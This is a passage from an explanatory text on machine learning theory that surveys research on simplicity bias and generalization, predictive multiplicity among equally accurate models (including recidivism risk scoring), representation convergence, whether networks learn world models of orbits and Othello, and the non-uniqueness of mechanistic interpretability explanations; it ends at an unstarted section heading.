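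*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied the same effect in networks with ten layers and seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The team drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by applying a standard compression method to the list of its 128 outputs. A function's probability was roughly proportional to 2^−K, much like the weight given to a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction.

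The rate of this fall matters because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), each function of complexity 40 would be about a thousand times less likely than one of complexity 20, but there are about a million times as many of them, so their total probability would be about a thousand times greater.

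Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that they were more probable in total.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Wider initial distributions also increased the test error on small samples from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

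This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the team changed the strength of the bias while keeping the architecture and the data the same. They could also predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks would learn by combining the functions' probabilities under random weights with their fit to the data. Gradient descent therefore seems to find each function that fits the data about as often as random sampling would. But the experiments used small networks on artificial problems, and Mingard and colleagues accept that training probably adds further biases that matter in large models.

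### Preferences instead of restrictions

Mingard and colleagues also tried discarding every function above a chosen level of complexity. Once this limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further made little difference to the strongly biased network, whose preference for simple functions was strong enough to make the limit unnecessary. The learner without a bias made more errors each time the limit rose.

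In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that this explains most of the puzzle. Wilson recommends combining a very flexible hypothesis class with a "soft inductive bias", meaning a preference for simple solutions. Such a learner can fit random labels, but it will find a simple pattern when the data have one.

The earlier curves through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) illustrate this. Suppose the learner allows any cubic, requires a perfect fit, and then minimizes a penalty equal to the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by γ^j, where j is the corresponding power of x. If γ is 10, the squared coefficient of x³ counts 100 times as much as that of x. The learner then chooses a curve very close to the straight line and predicts 3.89 at x = 4. If γ is 100, it predicts 3.995. But if we then observe that y is 10 at x = 4, the learner can switch to the cubic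 that passes through all four points, while a learner restricted to straight lines could not fit them all.

Wilson tested a similar penalty on polynomials with powers up to x¹⁵. Across three problems of different complexity and a range of sample sizes, the penalized polynomial predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial with the same powers.

On this view, large networks succeed partly because adding weights can strengthen their bias toward simple functions as well as enlarge the class of functions they can represent. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks compress into smaller files after training. He also cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network happened to fit its training data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. The method is impractical for large networks,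 but the result supports the view that solutions that fit the data and generalize well greatly outnumber those that fit but generalize poorly.

### Is simplicity the explanation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think these accounts don't justify the step from simplicity to good generalization. Researchers find that networks favour individual models with some property, such as a small norm or a short description. They call this property simplicity, and then assume that simple models generalize well. But the classical guarantees concern the capacity of a class of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model. They argue that the name "Occam's razor" makes an assumption about the data look like an established principle of method.

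The double descent example shows that such an assumption is necessary. Suppose the recorded output of 2.3 is correct after all, and the true weights are −1 and 3. The training data are the same, but the right answer for the new case is now 0.5. The learner with two weights is right, and the one with four is wrong because it favours small weights.

The preference also depends on how we describe the inputs. In the example with the single equation w₁ + w₂ = 2, suppose the second input is a length in centimetres. If we record it in millimetres, the training inputs become (1, 10), and the smallest-norm solution predicts about 0.02 for the case (1, 0) instead of 1.

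Wilson's best reply is that a theorem about individual models does exist. It resembles the finite-class bound, but uses the prior probability of the chosen model, P(h), in place of the size of the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every model h on new cases exceeds its training error by at most:

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n)

Here n is the number of examples. If we can describe a network in ℓ bits with a code we fixed in advance, we can set P(h) to 2^−ℓ. Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, its test error is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten classes will almost always need about 166,000 bits, because it contains all the information in the labels. The formula then gives 1.07, which guarantees nothing. Unlike a capacity bound, this bound can distinguish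 a network that has learned real labels from one that has memorized random ones. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this type in 2022 to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% probability, for a network with millions of weights.

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the guarantee is useful only if the models that fit the data are short in the chosen code, and that this is an assumption about the learning problem. Both sides seem to be right about different questions. For a particular network that fits its data and compresses well, the bound is a good reason to expect success on new cases from the same source, without assuming that the world is simple. But it doesn't explain why such a network exists for photographs of cats and ships but not for random labels.

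Further experiments support the link between simplicity and success. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses polynomials to approximate a network's outputs along paths between data points, and treats the network as simpler if lower powers are enough. This measure correlated with generalization across several architectures and data sets. Training with a penalty based on it also improved results on images, text and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. These results show that a preference for simplicity suits many of the tasks researchers study, but they don't explain why, which is what Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know.

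Part of the explanation may be that people simplify data when they collect and organize them, as Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest. This is plausible for a dataset like CIFAR-10, where every image has the same size and one of ten labels. It is less plausible for text from the internet, which developers gather with much less preparation.

The alternative is to explain each kind of data separately. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss one such explanation, from the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that natural images share statistical regularities, including similar patterns at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. This explanation may not apply to other kinds of data. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of a standard type of network was nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such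 as learning from tables. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' earlier finding that networks designed for photographs can predict tabular data, because a bias can be good enough to learn from a table without being the best one.

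## Do equally accurate models agree with one another?

A neural network's inductive bias favours some of the models that fit the data but does not narrow them down to one. Training the same network twice from different random weights usually produces two models with nearly the same accuracy. Accuracy is an average over many cases, so the two models may still make different predictions about a particular photograph or person.

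In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model h in the hypothesis class H whose error is within a chosen margin, ε, of the lowest error in the class:

error(h) ≤ lowest error in H + ε

If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set make conflicting predictions about the same case.

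### How much disagreement is possible?

Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they get the same 10 questions wrong, they agree on everything. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20 questions. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 18, since 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

If there are ten such models, and exactly one of them is wrong about each question, any two models still disagree on only 20 questions, but all 100 questions receive conflicting answers. Researchers use the term "ambiguity" for the proportion of cases on which at least two models in a set conflict. Adding a model can raise the ambiguity but never lower it.

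Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, prove a general limit on how much pairs of models can disagree on average. If m out of K models are wrong about a question, then m(K − m) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs contain one model that is right and one that is wrong. For a given average error, disagreement is greatest when the same number of models is wrong about every question. The average pair then disagrees on a share of the questions equal to m(K − m) divided by K(K − 1)/2. For the ten models this is 9/45, or 20%.

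### Identical training, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the average number of days a person is infectious. At first almost everyone can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of about β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. The early figures look the same, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5%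 in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which they started the search for the best fit.

They found a similar problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests on the copies, including badly distorted versions of the test photographs and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

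| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores on pixelated images varied about 20 times as much as their scores on ordinary ones, and a network's ordinary score did not reliably predict how well it would classify distorted images. On average, two networks gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Two networks with 76% accuracy would disagree on 48% of the ordinary photographs if they never mislabeled the same one, so the 16% average implies that most of their errors were on the same photographs.

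A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet images. More data and a larger network therefore reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. Current networks are much larger, so these figures are only a rough guide to them.

In a smaller medical test, the team trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting weights for the final stage of training. The networks performed similarly on photographs from the four types of camera that had supplied training data. On a fifth type, their performance varied more than chance would easily explain. Two of the networks estimated probabilities about equally reliably for the first four types, but their reliability differed clearly for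 the fifth.

Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions also varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise was unlikely to explain the variation for one skin type, with 798 test images (p = 0.03), but could explain it for another, with 437 images. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory, which seems right because they checked several groups.

A network can also fail on new data because a wrong rule predicts the training labels well. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the label, so we would expect any accurate network trained on those images to use it. If failures instead vary with the random seed, the training data did not require the faulty rule. One of the equally accurate networks may then already be better than the others, but the ordinary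 test cannot identify it.

Models can agree on ordinary data even when they rely on different clues. If most photographs of birds show them in the countryside, one network can recognize birds by their shape and another by the background, and the two will disagree only when a bird appears in a street. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained three models to use different visual clues when answering questions about images. The models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data.

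### Predictions about reoffending

Singh and Castillo measured multiplicity in a setting where predictions can affect a person's liberty. Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases and trained new models that add up points for features such as level of education. They tested the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, using five years of follow-up records.

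The study compared 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people, while the other 30% or so, about 560 people, received conflicting predictions. Two randomly chosen models agreed on 91% of people on average. By the formula above, that average could be as low as 54% for 78 models that each misclassify 35% of people.

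Most of the conflicts involved people whose scores were close to the threshold, even though the models weighted the features very differently. Singh and Castillo conclude that the existence of many equally accurate models need not make predictions severely arbitrary. They suggest that their additional requirements, such as the rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a person's score, may have helped. But the 78 models are a sample of the Rashomon set, and a larger sample could only add to the 560 people whose predictions depend on which model the prison service uses.

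They propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The original scoring models, before the search for fairer ones, wrongly flagged 43% of those who did not reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. Under the lowest-score policy, these figures are 28% and 31%. In the test group, the policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people and misses about 77 more reoffenders. Resolving the conflicts this way depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse, since the models cannot establish who will reoffend.

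Agreement between the models is also weak evidence that they are right. The original models were wrong about 35% of people. If the 78 models have a similar error rate and two of them disagree about 9% of people, both are wrong about roughly 30% of people.

### Sources of disagreement and ways to reduce it

Training involves several kinds of randomness, which Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied separately and together in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained networks in groups of 100, changing only the initial weights, only the order of the examples, only which units were temporarily switched off during training, or all three.

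On CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 86% accurate, networks in the Rashomon set gave conflicting labels to up to about half of the 10,000 test images. On a set of 10,000 clothing images, the share was usually below 20%. These figures measure ambiguity, so an image counts even if only one network disagrees with the rest.

The networks in a larger Rashomon set did not necessarily disagree more. On tabular data, changing the initial weights spread the networks' accuracies more widely, so fewer came within the chosen margin of the best. But these networks disagreed with one another more than those in the larger sets did. Apicella and colleagues conclude that equally accurate networks are not interchangeable, and recommend treating cases where the networks disagree as uncertain.

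In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to remove the disagreement by correcting the models. Their most effective method repeats four steps:

1. Find two models whose predicted probabilities differ greatly, and the group of cases where one is consistently higher than the other.
2. Use held-out data to see which model has the larger error on that group.
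3. Move that model's predictions towards the observed results and towards the average of all the models.
4. Keep the change only if it reduces the error on the held-out cases.

Suppose one model predicts an average probability of reoffending of 0.7 for a group of people, another predicts 0.4, and 45% of the group reoffended. The first model has the larger error. If the average prediction of all the models for this group is 0.5, and the method gives equal weight to that average and the observed rate, it lowers the first model's predictions by 0.225, to an average of 0.475.

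The researchers tested the method with 25 models on each of four data sets, one of which concerned reoffending among 6,172 people in the United States. They counted two models as disagreeing about a case if their predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.05. The method reduced the rate of disagreement by 90% to 99.8% and changed accuracy only slightly. They report relative reductions, but not how many people had conflicting predictions before or after the method was applied.

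Haghighat and colleagues argue that the resulting consensus is harder to challenge than any single model. This is fair when a challenge rests on a conflicting model. But they acknowledge that reconciling the models does not correct a bias that all of them share, because such a bias produces no disagreement to detect.

Another option is to refer doubtful cases to a person. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, average the predictions of several models, then check how close the result is to the threshold and how much each model's prediction varies when its input changes slightly. This greatly reduced the risk of missing an error compared with checking a single model, but required moderately more referrals. Errors that all the models make confidently remain hard to catch.

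### Do networks converge on the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as different networks improve, their representations become more alike, converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it turns that input into before producing an answer.

The study compared two networks by finding, for each picture in a collection, the other pictures whose representations were closest to it in each network. The similarity score is the average share of these nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks had representations more similar to one another. To compare a vision network with a language model, the study used pictures for the vision network and their captions for the language model. Better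 language models matched the vision networks more closely.

The highest of these scores between language and vision was 0.16 out of 1, so the networks shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours. Unrelated representations would share about 0.1 in a collection of 1,024 pictures, so the similarity is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

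In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures exaggerate convergence. Larger networks represent each picture with a longer list of numbers, which produces more accidental similarity when the number of pictures stays the same. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match between any two layers of the networks they compare, so deeper networks have more chances to match by accident.

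To correct for this, the team repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above a level rarely reached by chance. They then measured how closely similarity tracked the language model's capability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. As capability rose, networks agreed more about which inputs are close together, but not about the distances between them.

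Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best layer may have removed the trend. They consider it an open question whether models converge on a shared overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between the two kinds of measure is hard to interpret because they differ both in scale and in what they compare. The evidence for shared neighbours is therefore more secure than the evidence for a shared overall geometry.

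Even a perfect match between two models' representations would leave much undetermined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can match on one collection of inputs and differ on others, as the rival curves did beyond the observed points. Rotating a representation also leaves the distances between its points unchanged, so every student would have the same neighbours under both earlier accounts of the test scores. Two networks can give every input the same neighbours and still place the boundary between "yes" and "no" differently, so similar representations do not guarantee the same predictions.

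### What could cause convergence

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument that convergence can come from the world. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that a network learns to distinguish things that occur close together from random pairs. For some common training methods, the similarity it learns between a and b is, up to a constant:

ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

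If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information is ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. The probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions, so a vision network and a language model would learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to show in a picture. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover such cases. They found that more detailed captions made the representations more similar, as their account predicts. But the formula describes only how often things occur together. The three causal models of video games and aggression implied the same frequencies, so networks could converge on similarities based on these frequencies without representing what causes what.

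Shared data could also produce convergence. People often photograph and write about the same things. If they record birthdays more often than journeys to work, both pictures and text will overrepresent birthdays, and networks trained on either will learn similar distortions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. It also warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations.

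Some evidence suggests that models can agree without being trained on identical data. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi aligned a network trained on ImageNet with one trained on photographs of places, and performance remained good. But both were convolutional networks, so they shared an inductive bias.

A shared bias can be enough to make models converge even when the data allow many other solutions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network whose representations can converge perfectly, although most solutions that minimize its training error do not have matching representations. The data alone therefore cannot explain the convergence. Huh and colleagues list a preference for simple solutions among the possible causes of convergence, and acknowledge that researchers' shared goals and hardware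 may contribute.

Agreement of this kind can mislead, because learners with the same bias can make the same mistake. In the double descent example, learners biased toward small weights would do so if the true weights were large. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to. Comparing networks cannot settle this if they share a bias. A more direct test is to train a network on data from a known source, such as planetary orbits calculated from Newton's laws, and compare what it learns with those laws.

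## Does accurate prediction show that the right model was found?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler had no law of gravity, but he predicted the planets' positions accurately by treating each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton's later law of gravity explains the ellipses, and also the tides and the fall of a stone. Both accounts give nearly the same position for a planet next month, so a learner that predicts orbits well may have found either of them, or neither.

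In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer had 109 million weights. In each solar system, up to ten planets moved around a star according to Newton's laws. The network received only a sequence of positions and learned to predict the next ones.

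The model predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen. Its R², the share of the variation in the true positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

The team then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task. It now had to output the gravitational force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as:

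F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our solar system, the team supplied the true force at 1% of the positions, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. It produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five laws were nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the team gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

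This comparison favours the simple program. The force depends on the planet's mass, but when the star is much heavier, that mass cancels out of the planet's motion and can barely be identified from the positions. This cannot explain all the failures, however. In the test on our solar system, the team rescaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which removes the effect of its mass. They also trained a network on pairs of similarly heavy bodies, whose masses can be inferred from their motions, and again found a nonsensical law.

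### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might have learned Newton's mechanics in a form that doesn't help it predict force. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test for a world model, a learner's internal account of the states and rules that generate its observations. They started from Wolpert's theorem that no learner does best on all possible functions. The functions that a learner tends to return when data are scarce reveal its inductive bias. If a network has learned a world model, the functions it returns should be functions of that model's states.

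One of their simpler examples works like a board game with a single counter. The counter starts on square 1 of a row of five and moves right, moves left or stays. It cannot move left from square 1 or right from square 5. A network sees sequences of moves and learns to predict a legal next move. The state is the counter's square, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" lead to the same state, square 2. The probe then has four steps:

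1. Label each square "yes" or "no" at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small set of sequences, each with the label of the square where it ends.
3. Record the network's answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, and count how often sequences that end on the same square get the same answer and how often those that end on different squares get different answers.

The probe measures whether the network extrapolates based on the square. It doesn't score answers as right or wrong, because the small data set may not determine every label. On scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different squares, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

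For the orbits, the team fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets, each based on a simple function of the planets' true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. The models had almost certainly met Newton's law in their training text, so the difficulty was recognizing that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

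### Wrong boards, right moves

The board game Othello shows more clearly what a network can learn instead of the full state. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves without showing them a board. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. But on the inductive bias probe, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than a network with no training on Othello games. It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, while the untrained network scored 0.84.

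Different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to group such boards together. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards that did not. When fine-tuned to output the board itself, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one.

The game with one counter shows why this can happen. Squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so naming the legal moves requires only three categories: the first square, the last square and everything between. However, two moves to the left in a row are legal from square 3 but not from square 2, so a network that is right throughout the game must distinguish the two squares at some point. The probe shows that the network does not rely on this difference when it extrapolates on a new task,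 but it may still use the difference to predict moves.

Training on games also helped the transformer with some new tasks, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had not trained on games.

Earlier researchers had found more direct evidence of this in a network, Othello-GPT. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), it predicts a legal move for 99.94% of positions in random games. The researchers trained a decoder, a small separate model, to read the board from the network's activations, the numbers its intermediate layers compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when they changed the activations to match an edited board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. The original decoder was complex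 enough that it might have worked out the board itself. But later researchers could read and edit the board with a linear decoder, which only takes weighted sums, if they labelled discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

The researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and saw its moves change, which is good evidence that it uses the board to choose its moves. This may not be true of every board-game network. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used deliberately difficult sequences to make such networks predict illegal moves, and found that the decoded board was more accurate than the predicted moves, so the link between the two seemed weak in those networks.

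### From Kepler to Newton

The failure on orbits might have come from the transformer itself or from training choices. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed those choices and got different results.

Liu and colleagues first examined how Vafa and colleagues had supplied the positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own list of numbers, initially random. Before training, neighbouring bins therefore had no more in common than distant ones. The network had to learn from data which bins were close together, and it did so only partly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear decoder to read positions from these lists, R² was 0.86, and the points of a circle broke up into four blurred clusters. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate without a reliable map of space.

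Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. With this approach, small errors build up because each prediction becomes an input for the next. In some runs, the predicted planet fell into its star or flew off to infinity. The team therefore added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every training set size they tried.

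Finally, the team changed how many past positions the network could use. They used linear decoders to search inside the network for the forces and for the parameters of an ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long history, the network encoded the quantities Kepler would have used. With only two positions, it encoded Newton's.

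Two positions are enough because Newton's law is second-order, which means that it determines how a planet's velocity changes. If Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity, then to a good approximation:

next = current + (current − previous) + a Δt²

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step. Gravity adds the final term, which depends only on the planet's current position because the star's mass was always the same in these simulations.

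For example, take units in which the acceleration at distance r is 1/r², with the star at (0, 0) and Δt = 0.2. A planet on a circular orbit was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Repeating its last step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the star with an acceleration of 1, which subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. One position would not be enough, because it does not show how fast the planet is moving. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the stars' masses varied, so a network would need at least a third position to calculate how strongly the star pulls.

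The equation is also a reason to be cautious about the decoders, because we can rearrange it to get the acceleration from the previous, current and next positions. If a network holds its two inputs and an accurate prediction, a linear decoder could combine them to recover the force even if the network never calculated it as a separate step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders reveal only implicit knowledge, and that researchers must know in advance which quantities to look for.

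Allowing only two positions is a restriction bias. The network with 100 positions could have learned the same rule by ignoring the other 98, but its inductive bias favored the ellipse over that rule.

### Which orbit model is right?

The Keplerian network predicted better over long horizons. The Newtonian network must estimate the planet's velocity from two positions only 0.2 units of time apart, so an error of 0.001 in one of them changes the velocity by 0.005. Over the next 50 steps, or 10 units of time, this can make the prediction wrong by 0.05 or more. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions can average out many such errors. Anyone who chose between these networks by their accuracy on long predictions would therefore have rejected the one that encoded Newton's force.

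For a single planet orbiting a fixed star, Kepler's description is also true, but the Newtonian and Keplerian models make different predictions outside the training task. If a collision suddenly changed the planet's velocity, two positions recorded afterward would be enough to predict the new orbit with Newton's law, but most of the 100 positions available to the Keplerian network would still come from the old orbit. The models are therefore not empirically equivalent, but testing them on more undisturbed orbits would not reveal the difference.

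Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding, which also requires finding the law that generates the data. They speculate, plausibly, that only a network that has found such a law could cope with radically new situations. The Newtonian network might still fail if the star's mass changed, because every star in its training data had the same mass.

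Their experiments show that the failure Vafa and colleagues reported depended partly on training choices, so it is not good evidence that transformers in general cannot learn Newton's mechanics. The experiments do not overturn the earlier result, because they measured what a network encodes and not how it extrapolates on a new task. Both teams also used special-purpose networks trained on one kind of data. Training a network to predict orbits, collisions and falling stones together would more strongly favor a law that covers them all.

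### Does looking inside settle the matter?

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what algorithm a network carries out by examining its internal parts. They can inspect every weight and change any activation, so this approach seems to offer a way around the limits of prediction. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's standard tests identify only one explanation.

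The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be calculated from simpler steps in several ways. Algorithm A below checks that at least one input is true but not both. Algorithm B checks for either of the two combinations in which only one input is true.

| x | y | A: x or y | A: x and y | B: x and not y | B: y and not x | XOR |
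|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Intervening on the network might show which algorithm it follows, even though the algorithms give the same outputs. Suppose we think a certain unit holds the value of "x and y" in algorithm A. We run the network on the inputs (1, 0), where this value is 0, and replace the unit's activation with the one it has for (1, 1), where the value is 1. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If the network follows algorithm A, its output should change from 1 to 0.

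Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms in this way. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to parts of the network that passed every intervention, and both algorithms had such matches. They also worked in the other direction and looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits, and each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. In total, the network of six hidden units had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

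Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Requiring a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but it stopped falling at about four functions. Preferring the smallest circuit also left more than one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

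These tests accept too many explanations. Missing data cannot be the cause, since the researchers had complete access to the networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this result. If researchers may use any function, however complicated, to match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm, every algorithm matches every network under fairly weak assumptions.

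One experiment demonstrated this with untrained language models that had random weights. The models could not complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, but an algorithm for the task still passed 100% of the interchange interventions. Allowing only linear matches between the algorithm and the network avoids the theorem, but it also adds an inductive bias, the assumption that networks store information linearly. The test still has some value without this restriction, because simpler matches became sufficient as training went on.

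*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every explanation with what the same method finds in a randomized network. It also points out that a network may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient for the same behaviour, in which case it is a mistake to search for the one true mechanism and correct to find more than one.

Something similar happens in small language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Changing the activations of 12 selected units often made a model score the intermediate answer, Simba, above the final answer, Scar. This worked in 28 cases across the three models, and in 17 of them, either of two groups with no units in common could produce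 the change alone.

### How much can stricter tests establish?

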